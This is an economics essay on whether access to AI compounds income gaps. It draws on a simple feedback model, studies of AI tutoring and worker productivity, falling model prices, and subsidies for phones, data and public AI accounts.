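In Project Deal, some people lost a few dollars on a deal because the other side had a better model. That is a small problem if it happens once, but a larger one if people who lose money this year can afford less AI next year. If people with higher incomes buy more AI, the AI raises their skills or earnings, and they spend the higher earnings on still more AI, then a modest difference in income today could become a large one over a career.

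Even with such a loop, income gaps may not grow indefinitely, because they also tend to shrink for ordinary reasons, as when a high earner has a worse year or a young worker gets promoted. The gaps grow only if the loop widens them more than these changes narrow them.

### A simple model of the loop

Economists often measure an income gap as the logarithm of one income divided by the other. This log gap is zero when the incomes are equal, and it grows by the same amount each time the ratio doubles. The model needs three numbers:

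- *r*, the persistence of the gap, is the share of this year's log gap that would remain next year without AI.
- *e* is the income elasticity of AI use.
- *b* is the percentage rise in next year's income that results from 1% more AI use this year.

The gap in AI use is *e* times the income gap, and it adds *b* × *e* times the income gap to next year's figure. Therefore:

next year's log income gap = (*r* + *b* × *e*) × this year's log income gap

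The gap grows only if *r* + *b* × *e* is greater than 1. The table shows two people over time, one of whom initially earns twice as much as the other, with *r* at 0.95 and *e* at 0.7.

| Effect of AI use on later income (*b*) | *r* + *b* × *e* | Income ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no effect) | 0.95 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.985 | 1.81 |
| 0.10 | 1.02 | 2.33 |

In the middle row the gap still shrinks, but much more slowly than it would without AI. AI can therefore benefit the richer person more for decades without the gap ever growing. Someone who warns that AI "increases inequality" could mean either that the gap will grow or that it will shrink less than it otherwise would.

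With these values of *r* and *e*, the gap grows when *b* is above 0.071. At that threshold, doubling a person's AI use would raise their income the following year by about 5%, which is a lot for one year.

### Which of these numbers are known

All three values are illustrative, and only *e* comes from AI data. Anthropic estimated it from Claude use across countries, so it may not apply to individuals. Google's comparison of occupations gave a value of *e* above 2.5, which would lower the tipping point for *b* to 0.02. But among Danish workers in the same job, earnings made little difference to whether they used ChatGPT. Falling prices could lower *e* if they let poorer people use more AI.

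Conversation counts also don't show how much computation each conversation uses. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic sorted work conversations by the pay of the occupation that usually does the task. A typical conversation in the best-paid third used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the worst-paid third. The pattern has large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

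Researchers can estimate *r* from earnings records, but it differs between countries and groups, so 0.95 is only an assumption. The argument depends most on *b*, which nobody has measured.

The model also assumes that each year of AI use adds to later income on top of what earlier years added. That makes sense if people learn something lasting or invest the extra money. If AI only makes people more productive while they are using it, as a better tool would, the gap grows once and then stops:

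log income gap with AI = log income gap without AI ÷ (1 − *b* × *e*)

Here *b* is the effect on the same year's income. If *b* is 0.10, someone who would have earned twice as much as another person earns 2.11 times as much, and the ratio stays constant after that. Compounding therefore depends more on what people retain from using AI than on how much it helps them at the time.

### Do people get better at AI by using it?

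People could keep the skill they gain in using AI. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 points when it also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

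The longer-term users also brought harder tasks to Claude. They were 7 percentage points more likely to use it for their jobs, and they more often worked through tasks with Claude step by step instead of handing them over.

Practice could explain these differences, but so could early-adopter bias, since the people who try a technology first differ from those who come later. For example, a programmer who signed up for Claude in its first month was probably already good at giving precise instructions. Comparing people on the same task removes only part of this bias, because two people can ask for the same financial model and differ greatly in how well they describe it.

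Survivorship bias could also produce the result, because the data include only people who kept using Claude. Suppose 100 people sign up on the same day. Half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. Nobody improves, but within six months half of the less successful group stops using Claude. The remaining 50 people at 80% and 25 at 60% average about 73%, a rise of 3 points, which is about as large as the one in Anthropic's comparison.

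Following the same people over time avoids much of this problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's own staff and found that each employee's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But the tools were improving too, so the employees may have produced more without getting better at using AI. They also work for a company that builds these tools, and the finding is about their output, not their pay.

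### How long a head start lasts

Even if people learn by using AI, a head start compounds only if they keep learning. If learning levels off after six months, when most people are competent, someone who starts two years late will soon be about as good as the early starters. But if each year of practice makes the next year's practice more valuable, the latecomer may never catch up.

The best evidence on how these gaps could change comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert, and judged whether the session succeeded. A session counted as a verified success only with firm evidence, such as a program passing its tests.

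Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from basic competence, and deep expertise adds only a little. Novices also gave up more easily. Of their sessions that ran into trouble, 19% failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

This pattern is good news for latecomers who can reach basic competence. But the expertise involved is knowledge of the subject, such as accounting, which people usually get from schooling or a job. Formal training in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

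The novice's disadvantage may be partly a result of how it was measured, because Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes smoothly can make its user look more knowledgeable. The study also compares different people at one point in time, so it can't show how quickly a novice improves.

### Weaker performers often gain more

The loop would weaken if AI helped less skilled people more than others. Several experiments have found that it does. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. The researchers also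 found signs that agents learned from the assistant and became more fluent in English.

Agents doing the same job for the same company tend to have similar schooling, so comparing them is a poor test of whether AI narrows gaps across society. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, addressed this limitation with an experiment on 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants had to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

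The table shows average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's results are. Zero is the average score of less educated people without AI, and the other scores are calculated from the study's estimates.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap between groups | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

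AI closed about three quarters of the education gap when both groups had it. Less educated people with the assistant did much better than more educated people without it. If only the more educated group had AI, the gap would grow from 0.55 to 1.38.

Some of the improvement remained without the AI. Everyone did an unaided follow-up immediately afterwards. Less educated people who had used AI earlier scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less educated people who had not, but still 0.20 lower than more educated people who had. The experiment took about 21 minutes, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a year of use.

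Other studies have found the opposite. Daniotti and colleagues found, in data on more than 160,000 programmers, that the productivity gains went mainly to experienced ones, as Cruces and colleagues report in their review of earlier work. In an experiment by Otis and colleagues, Kenyan entrepreneurs got business advice from an AI assistant. Their average revenues and profits did not change significantly, but businesses that were already doing well gained and those doing badly lost.

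The Kenyan result is especially important because it concerns money, while most of the other experiments measured the speed or quality of work, and improvements in those may never raise the worker's pay. If *b* is positive for successful entrepreneurs and negative for struggling ones, AI would widen the gap between them even if both groups used it equally.

### Why the results differ

The kind of task explains some of the disagreement. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. A support agent with a customer's billing problem can usually follow the assistant's suggestion. An entrepreneur who gets ten plausible suggestions has to know which suit a small shop with little cash, and bad advice can cost money.

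Skill with AI also matters. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people studied a technical subject with or without AI. Their grades and prior knowledge didn't predict how much AI helped them, but their ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them did. People who were bad at this gained little or did worse than they would have without AI. Giving participants conceptual maps of the subject made results more equal, so a cheap aid may partly replace long practice.

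Another reason is that experiments decide who gets AI, and outside experiments it is mostly people with better jobs who have it. Suppose 16% of lower-paid workers and 66% of higher-paid ones use AI, roughly as in the New York Fed's survey, and it raises the output of the lower-paid users by 30% and that of the higher-paid users by 10%. The average gain across all workers in each group is:

average gain = share who use AI × gain per user

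That gives 4.8% for the lower-paid group and 6.6% for the higher-paid group. The higher-paid group pulls further ahead even though AI helps each lower-paid user three times as much. At these rates of use, the gap would narrow only if lower-paid users gained more than about 4.1 times as much as higher-paid ones.

Higher output may not raise a weaker worker's pay, either. According to the same review, much of the narrowing between weaker and stronger workers on simple writing tasks may come from people pasting in the AI's text with little or no change. An employer who notices this might automate the task instead. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. The workers AI helps most with a task could therefore have fewer chances to be hired for it.

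### AI tutors and the price of a human one

Education may be where AI could do most to close gaps, because rich families already pay for private tutors and poor families can't. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people practising for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. AI tutoring was statistically equivalent to tutoring by human experts. One AI tutor cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, while a human tutor cost $4.81.

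At that price, the model would cost almost nothing even in a very poor country. The student would still need a device, a connection, and a good enough grasp of English or another language the model handles well. Speed may also matter. In the mathematics sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, practised more successfully and learned more. This is only a correlation, but companies do charge extra for faster replies.

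Two randomised trials have tested AI tutoring in West African schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports the World Bank's trial in Nigeria, and *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) reports the trial Google ran in Sierra Leone with the organisation Fab AI.

| | Nigeria, 2024 | Sierra Leone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 1,328 in 9 schools | 1,763 in 12 schools |
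| AI | Microsoft's free Copilot | Google's Gemini Pro |
| Use | Twelve after-school sessions over six weeks | Half of mathematics lessons for eight weeks |
| Comparison group | No extra sessions | Ordinary mathematics lessons |
| Effect, in standard deviations | 0.31 overall, 0.24 in English | 0.26 in mathematics |
| Students who gained more | Better-off and stronger students, and girls | Stronger students |

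An effect of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. In both trials, students worked in pairs on shared computers or tablets while a teacher guided the lesson.

In Nigeria, students with AI also got up to 18 more hours of English practice than the others, so the extra time may explain some of the effect. Only about 64% of the students assigned to the programme took the final test, compared with 50% of the comparison group. De Simone and colleagues still found a positive effect after adjusting for the missing students in two ways. When they left out the largest school, the effect fell from 0.31 to 0.16 and was only weakly significant. However, students in the programme also did better in their regular English exam, which covered the whole year's material.

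The trial in Sierra Leone was a fairer comparison because AI replaced ordinary lessons instead of adding to them. Its estimate is imprecise, ranging from 0.03 to 0.49. Google also has an interest in the result, although it hired an outside company to write and run the tests.

### Have other trials confirmed these results?

The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) confirms that the Nigerian data and code produce the published numbers. This rules out calculation errors, but it is not a new trial. The Sierra Leone trial comes closer to a replication, since it found an effect of similar size in another country and subject. A larger series of trials is under way. One of them, registered as *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, is testing Gemini in science lessons in India and runs until February 2027.

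An earlier experiment in Ghana, which De Simone and colleagues cite, was closer to what a child could do without a computer lab. Students who could study with an AI mathematics tutor on a phone for an hour a week improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than students who could not.

The wider research on mathematics is also positive. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review that pools 37 studies and adds new ones every two months, puts the average effect of generative AI at 0.52 standard deviations, down from 0.57 in its previous version. The effects were larger when AI supplemented a teacher's instruction, and in groups, teacher-led lessons and tutoring than when students worked individually. A child alone with a free chatbot may therefore learn less than the average suggests.

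How students use AI may affect what they remember. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. They allowed half of the groups to use AI. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who had asked AI to explain things and faded among those who had it write for them. However, students chose how to use AI, so these two sets of students may have differed in other ways, and only 9% of AI users mainly had it do the work.

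### Tutoring can narrow one gap and widen another

In both West African trials, the average student learned more with AI, but students who were already ahead gained the most. In Sierra Leone, the effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in starting score. If the overall effect of 0.26 applies to an average student, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. De Simone and colleagues suggest that the poorest Nigerian students benefited less partly because many had hardly used a computer before.

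AI could therefore narrow the gap between a Sierra Leonean school and a richer one elsewhere while widening the gap between students within the Sierra Leonean classroom. The gap between the schools would narrow only if the richer school gained less from AI, and its students probably use AI too.

The trials also removed most of the costs a family would normally face. Schools provided the computers, the connection and a trained teacher. The students in Sierra Leone used Gemini's Pro model, which free accounts no longer include.

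### What two centuries of technology suggest

Earlier technologies have a longer record than AI. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) separate how long a technology takes to reach a country from how intensively people there use it in the long run. They found that the delay between new technologies reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones has shrunk, while the difference in how intensively the two groups use them has grown.

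The table lists some of the 25 technologies in Comin and Mestieri's (2014) slides on this research. The last column converts their estimates into percentages of the Western level, after allowing for differences in income. It averages over all countries with data, including Western ones.

| Technology | Year invented | Average years to arrive | Long-run use compared with the West |
|---|---|---|---|
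| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 119 | 98% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 45 | 77% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 50 | 40% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 32% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 16 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 13 | 47% |
| Internet | 1983 | 7 | 38% |

The trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached the typical non-Western country 49 years after the typical Western one, and that the lag for a technology invented in 1983 is about four years. The trend in how intensively countries use technologies is less smooth. The large change came in the late nineteenth century, and poorer countries have since come closer to the West in their use of computers than they did in their use of cars.

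Average income in Western countries was about 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The slow arrival of new technologies outside the West explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use of them explains it in the twentieth. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that these two factors together account for 80% of the divergence since 1820, a result that depends on their model of how technology raises income.

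Comin and Mestieri's explanation for the difference in intensity resembles the AI loop. People learn to use technology productively by using it, and what they learn makes the next technology easier to adopt. Countries that industrialised early kept adding to this knowledge, while others had fewer chances to acquire it. They call this a "vicious circle", but present it only as the most natural candidate. They had set aside causes such as geography, which hardly changed, and institutions, which became more alike, but they did not measure the knowledge itself.

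### Does AI fit the historical pattern?

AI fits the first half of the pattern well. Less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, about 16% of working-age people in the Global South were using generative AI. Few earlier technologies reached so many people in poorer countries so quickly.

It is too early to say whether AI fits the divergence that Comin and Mestieri describe. They compare older technologies with newer ones, which is different from observing a gap that widens for a year or two while people are still adopting AI. A fair test would compare the long-run gap in AI use with the long-run gap in internet use, but AI use has not settled yet.

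In the short-run data, AI use has become more even among American states. The gap between richer and poorer American households has also narrowed when measured as a ratio. Use has not become more even between rich and poor countries.

Claude use appears to depart from the historical pattern when measured relative to income, as Comin and Mestieri measure technology use. By that standard, poorer countries use Claude more intensively than rich ones, because use rises more slowly than income. But Anthropic's index counts conversations. If agents do most of the valuable work in future, the important gap between rich and poor countries will be in computation, and that gap could be much larger.

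No study has yet followed individuals long enough to show compounding. The tutoring trials lasted about two months, and Contractor and Reyes tested their students again after a week. A proper test would give some people better AI at random and track both groups' AI use, spending and income for several years. Without random assignment, researchers could not easily tell whether better AI had raised people's incomes or people with rising incomes had bought better AI.

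## What lowers the cost of access: falling prices and public programmes

Cheaper AI would weaken the loop in which higher earners buy more AI and then earn more, because poorer people could buy more too. The main reason to expect this is that the price of a given level of capability has been falling very quickly. Governments, universities and charities can also pay for some of what people need, from the phone to the model.

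### How fast prices are falling

The latest measurement comes from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, dated 2 December. They used weekly records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. For each week from February 2024 to October 2026, they compared models' list prices after allowing for capability, speed, the amount of text a model can handle at once, whether it reasons before answering, and whether anyone can download it. The price of a model with the same features fell by 71% a year, so it halved in less than seven months:

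price after *t* years = price today × 0.29^*t*

At that rate, the agent job that costs $17 with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $4.90 in a year, $1.40 in two years and 40 cents in three.

Customers get this saving only if they change models, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Weighted by use, prices of existing models rose about 11% a year, because two popular models became more expensive after launching at low prices. The average price customers paid per token fell only 17% a year, which suggests that most of the improvement went into getting better AI and little into lowering their bills. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models by changing one line of code, whereas on a free plan the company decides when its users switch.

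The price per token can mislead if newer models write more tokens, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole tests. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year among the models that offered the best value at the time, and about half as fast among all models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, followed token prices within classes of model and found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Models in each class also improve, so Du's figures probably understate the fall in price at a fixed level of capability.

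| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Token price, same model features | 71% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of the same test score, best-value models | 80–90% |
| Du, economy models | Token price within the class | 47% |
| Du, mid-tier models | Token price within the class | 36% |

How fast prices fall also depends on how hard the task is. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold in a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Prices are therefore falling fastest for capabilities that were recently expensive.

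Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold fall in prices each year to better algorithms. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition lower prices further. One common method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

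Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use. A small model might match last year's best model on mathematics problems and still be worse at handling an unusual customer request.

### From the frontier to an open-weight model

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies can sell access to it and compete on price. The release of an open-weight model with a particular capability is a useful sign that the capability will soon be cheap.

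In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported from its own tests that the model matched systems only two months old.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. On published science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

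Other estimates of the lag are shorter. Epoch AI puts it at an average of four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks. The institute rated another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. However, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on its own software test.

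Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate, with the longer end more likely for long tasks and unfamiliar problems. However, a model that is free to download can still cost money to use. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on data-centre chips, and a person with a cheap phone would need somebody else to run it.

### From the frontier to a free plan

A free plan can include a frontier model on the day it comes out, but with tight limits on use. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, free users could send it five prompts a day, which is enough to try the model but not to rely on it for work.

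In one case, free users waited about four months for routine access to a model that matched the frontier. GPT-5, the frontier model when it came out on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. On 17 December, Google released Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 150.9, and made it the standard model in the free Gemini app. The margin of error on Flash's score runs from 144 to 158, so the true lag could have been several months longer, or zero.

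Version names can make the lag between paid and free access look much shorter than it is. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), paid plans got GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026, and free users started getting the smaller GPT-6 Luna the next day. The release notes do not compare Luna with older frontier models.

Companies can remove capabilities from free plans, as Google did in October 2026 when free Gemini users lost Flash. The Flash-Lite model they still have may be better than the Flash of December 2025, but the change immediately widened the gap between them and paying users.

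### A rising level and a persistent lag

A person's AI can become more capable even as it falls further behind the frontier. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. By that measure, someone using it had better AI than the richest person in the world could have bought in early August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

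For many purposes, how capable a person's AI is matters more than how far it lags behind the best available. In a negotiation or a competition for customers, the lag matters too, and someone who stays six months behind can keep losing even as their own AI improves.

A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in capability:

capability gap = progress of the frontier per month × lag in months

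If the best available AI improves by one point a month, a user who is six months behind is six points behind. If the pace doubles, the same delay leaves that user twelve points behind. So optimists who say everyone will soon have today's best AI and pessimists who say poorer people will always be behind can both be right.

### Why the best AI can get more expensive

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper every year, but the best performance available can get more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on tests rose 3- to 18-fold each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If a test costs $10 to run on the best model today, the same score might cost $1 to $2 in a year, while the new best score might cost $30 to $180. Someone with a fixed budget therefore gets better AI but still falls further behind people who can keep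 paying for the best.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that this burden could persist. Recent training methods help models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it has to pay for those outputs every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of a given capability falls so quickly that the burden on any particular task is temporary, though it adds that the fall could slow if models below a certain size prove too small for general agent work.

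The reply is convincing for tasks that stay the same. At the rates Zhang and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues found, today's $17 agent job would cost 17 cents in two to four years, and a company might give it away. But people who can pay will probably have moved on to larger jobs by then. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) reports that its typical "power user" already uses seven times as much computation as its typical user.

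Companies also keep the most computation-heavy products for people who pay the most. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously on their own computers in the cloud and use GPT-6 Astra. Among individuals, only Pro subscribers outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area could get one. In May 2026, Google listed five research reports a month and no general agent on its free plan, compared with 120 reports a day and up to 200 agent requests on its top plan.

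### Have companies cut their free plans?

Nilesh Jasani, the founder of the Singapore company GenInnov, argues in Asia Times that AI is breaking the pattern of earlier technologies, which started as luxuries and then spread. He says chips are so scarce that companies ration them in favour of their biggest customers. He writes that Google cut its free tier "by up to 92% overnight" in late 2025, and that this massively affected image generation.

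The documented cuts to free use of the Gemini app are smaller than the 92% Jasani reports. Jasani gives no source for that figure, which may refer to the separate free allowance for developers. Android Authority's *Gemini 3 Pro is so good* (2025) reports that Google reduced free images made with its Nano Banana Pro model from three a day to two, and replaced the five daily prompts to Gemini 3 Pro with "basic access", a limit that could change often. By May 2026, Google's help page listed up to 20 free images a day, though with a different model, Nano Banana 2.

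Jasani's broader point about rationing has better support. Google warns on its help page that limits can change without notice, and that when capacity is short, people without a Pro or Ultra plan may face tighter limits first. A free user therefore has no guarantee of the same service next month, which matters to someone who has built a small business around it.

In 2026, OpenAI removed the limit on text chats from ChatGPT's free plan (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026).

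| Date | Change for free users | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini: variable access to the Pro model, fewer Nano Banana Pro images | Worse |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT: unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna | Mostly better |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT: GPT-6 Luna replaces the older Luna | Better |
| October 2026 | Gemini: only Flash-Lite remains | Worse |

Ordinary text chat is now cheap enough that companies can more easily offer it without limits, so free plans have not shrunk in every respect. Companies still ration images, stronger models and agents. Competition may also protect free users, because someone who loses access to a good model in Gemini can switch to ChatGPT if it works on their phone and in their language.

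### Cheaper phones

None of this helps people who have no phone. In October 2025, the GSMA and six large African operators proposed minimum specifications for a 4G smartphone costing $30 to $40. They were asking manufacturers to make such a phone, and rising memory prices have since made the $30 target unachievable. The family in the earlier example, which can save $5 a month, would need six months to save for a $30 phone instead of eight.

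Governments can lower the price sooner by cutting taxes on phones. Kenya removed its 16% value-added tax on handsets in 2009, and the GSMA has credited this with a rise of more than 200% in handset sales over about two years. The tax cut can't explain the whole rise, because phones were already getting cheaper and the rapid spread of mobile money gave Kenyans a new reason to own one. Kenya brought the tax back in 2013.

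The cost of a tax cut on phones depends on how many people would have bought one anyway. Suppose a 20% tax brings the price of a phone to $39. If the government removes the tax and sellers pass on the whole saving, the price falls to $32.50. If sales then rise from 100 phones to 120, the government loses $6.50 on each of the original 100, or $650. That is $32.50 for each extra phone, the same as it would cost to give the 20 new buyers free phones. The tax cut is easier to run, though, because officials don't have to identify who those 20 people are.

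South Africa limited this waste in April 2025 by removing a 9% luxury duty only from smartphones that cost less than 2,500 rand, or about $135. But $135 is more than three times the price of an entry-level phone in the region, so the cut also benefits many people who are not among the poorest.

Instalment plans let people buy a phone without paying the full price at once. In 2020, Google and the Kenyan mobile operator Safaricom launched a plan that let customers pay for a smartphone at 20 shillings a day, then about 20 US cents. M-KOPA, a company that sells phones and other goods on credit in several African countries, has served more than five million customers. Lenders can offer credit to people with no bank account because they can lock the phone remotely if payments stop.

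The family in the example could get its $39 phone in the first month and pay for it over eight months. If the lender added 30% for interest and unpaid debts, the phone would cost about $51 and take ten months to pay off. The loan could be worth taking if the phone helps somebody find work, but a family that falls ill in the sixth month may lose the use of the phone when it needs to look up symptoms or borrow money.

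These programmes measure phones sold or loans repaid, which does not show how many buyers already owned a phone or later used a chatbot.

### Help with data

Subsidising data for text chats would be cheap. If each question and answer uses 100 kilobytes, 100 megabytes a month would cover a thousand exchanges. At about $3 a gigabyte, that costs about 30 cents a month, so a government could provide it to ten million people for about $36 million a year. It would mainly help people who have a phone but keep running out of data.

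An operator could achieve the same by not charging for data used by a particular chatbot. Facebook did this for a small set of websites with its Free Basics service in the 2010s. India's telecoms regulator banned such arrangements in 2016 because they let operators favour some services over others. Free data for a single company's chatbot would raise the same objection, and users might never find out that another one handles their language better. A general data allowance avoids this but costs more if people use it for video.

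The United States tried a much larger subsidy, the Affordable Connectivity Program, which took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households, with higher discounts on tribal lands. Congress provided $14.2 billion, and about 23 million households enrolled. In a survey by the Federal Communications Commission, 68% of participants said they had unreliable internet access or none before enrolling. The rest already had a steady connection, so for them the programme mostly freed money for other things. It ended in June 2024 when the funds ran out, and participants had to pay the full price or find a cheaper plan.

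### AI accounts from governments, universities and libraries

Large institutions can buy AI accounts for much less than individuals pay. In 2025, California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, covering more than 460,000 students and about 63,000 staff. That works out at roughly $1.80 a person each month, less than a tenth of the price of Plus. The saving is smaller if many people never log in:

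cost per active user = cost per account ÷ share of accounts in use

If one person in five used the account, each active user would cost the university $9 a month. Some of these users would have been content with the free plan.

*How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) announced the first partners in OpenAI's Education for Countries programme in January 2026: Estonia, the United Arab Emirates, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and Italy's association of university rectors. The programme is meant to combine access to AI tools with training, certificates and research on learning. The announcement gives no price, number of students or measured result, though Estonia's own 2025 plan was to start with about 20,000 upper-secondary students. Most of these partners are high- or middle-income countries, so the programme has not begun where people are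 least able to pay.

Osborne, who heads the part of OpenAI that makes these agreements, OpenAI for Countries, argues that income alone doesn't determine who uses advanced AI. Vietnam and Pakistan, for example, are among the heaviest users of agent tools per person. But the comparison covers about 70 countries chosen because they use ChatGPT most. It suggests that people in some poorer countries have a use for advanced tools, but it is weaker evidence that most people there can afford them.

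Some free accounts go only to specialists. OpenAI's release notes describe a plan that gives approved life-science laboratories up to 30 free ChatGPT Business seats for up to a year. At launch, only laboratories at American universities could apply.

Libraries could reach people whom schools and universities miss. A library computer gives a visitor a large screen, a keyboard, a connection and often a librarian who can help, and a free chatbot costs the library nothing extra. Paid accounts are harder to provide, because an individual subscription is for one person and visitors should not see one another's conversations. A library would need a licence that gives each visitor a private session. It would also have to ration agent jobs, since a few visitors could use up a month's allowance in a day.

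### Publicly run models

A government can also pay for the model itself. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than a thousand languages. The non-profit Public AI put it online as a free chatbot. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models at release, and training on text in many languages doesn't guarantee good answers in all of them. But a public developer can work on languages whose speakers are unlikely to buy a subscription.

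Jasani objects that governments buy "yesterday's capability" because they move more slowly than the frontier. This objection applies more to training a national model than to running an existing one. An open-weight model four to eight months behind the frontier would be more than good enough for most questions, and a public service could replace it whenever a better one appeared.

DeepSeek's list prices in CAISI's evaluation were $1.74 per million tokens read, $3.48 per million written and about 1.5 cents per million reread. The table uses these prices to give a rough yearly bill for a million people, based on the short question and large agent job from the earlier examples.

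| Use by each person | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 short questions a month | $4 million | $34 million |
| One large agent job a week | $103 million | $884 million |

Even a poor country could afford the questions, at about $4 a person each year. The agent jobs would cost about $103 a person, which could exceed what a very poor country's government spends per person on health care. The table also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens and finish the job. The cheaper model would probably fail more often, and the public service would pay for the failed attempts too.

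### Do public subscriptions mainly help vendors?

Critics can object that governments that buy chatbot subscriptions give public money to some of the world's most valuable companies and get little lasting benefit. Students learn one company's product and may feel they have to keep it when the contract ends. A farmer who can't read, or whose language the model handles badly, gains almost nothing from a better subscription. The same money could pay teachers or buy phones.

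A public payment to a private AI vendor, like a school's purchase of textbooks from a private publisher, should be judged by how much more it lets people do. A public buyer can ask for a low price, payment only for accounts in use, and the right to move students' work to another service, and it can insist on training. Danish workers were much more likely to use a chatbot when their employer added training and encouragement than when it only provided the chatbot, which suggests that it is a mistake for a government to spend its entire budget on accounts.

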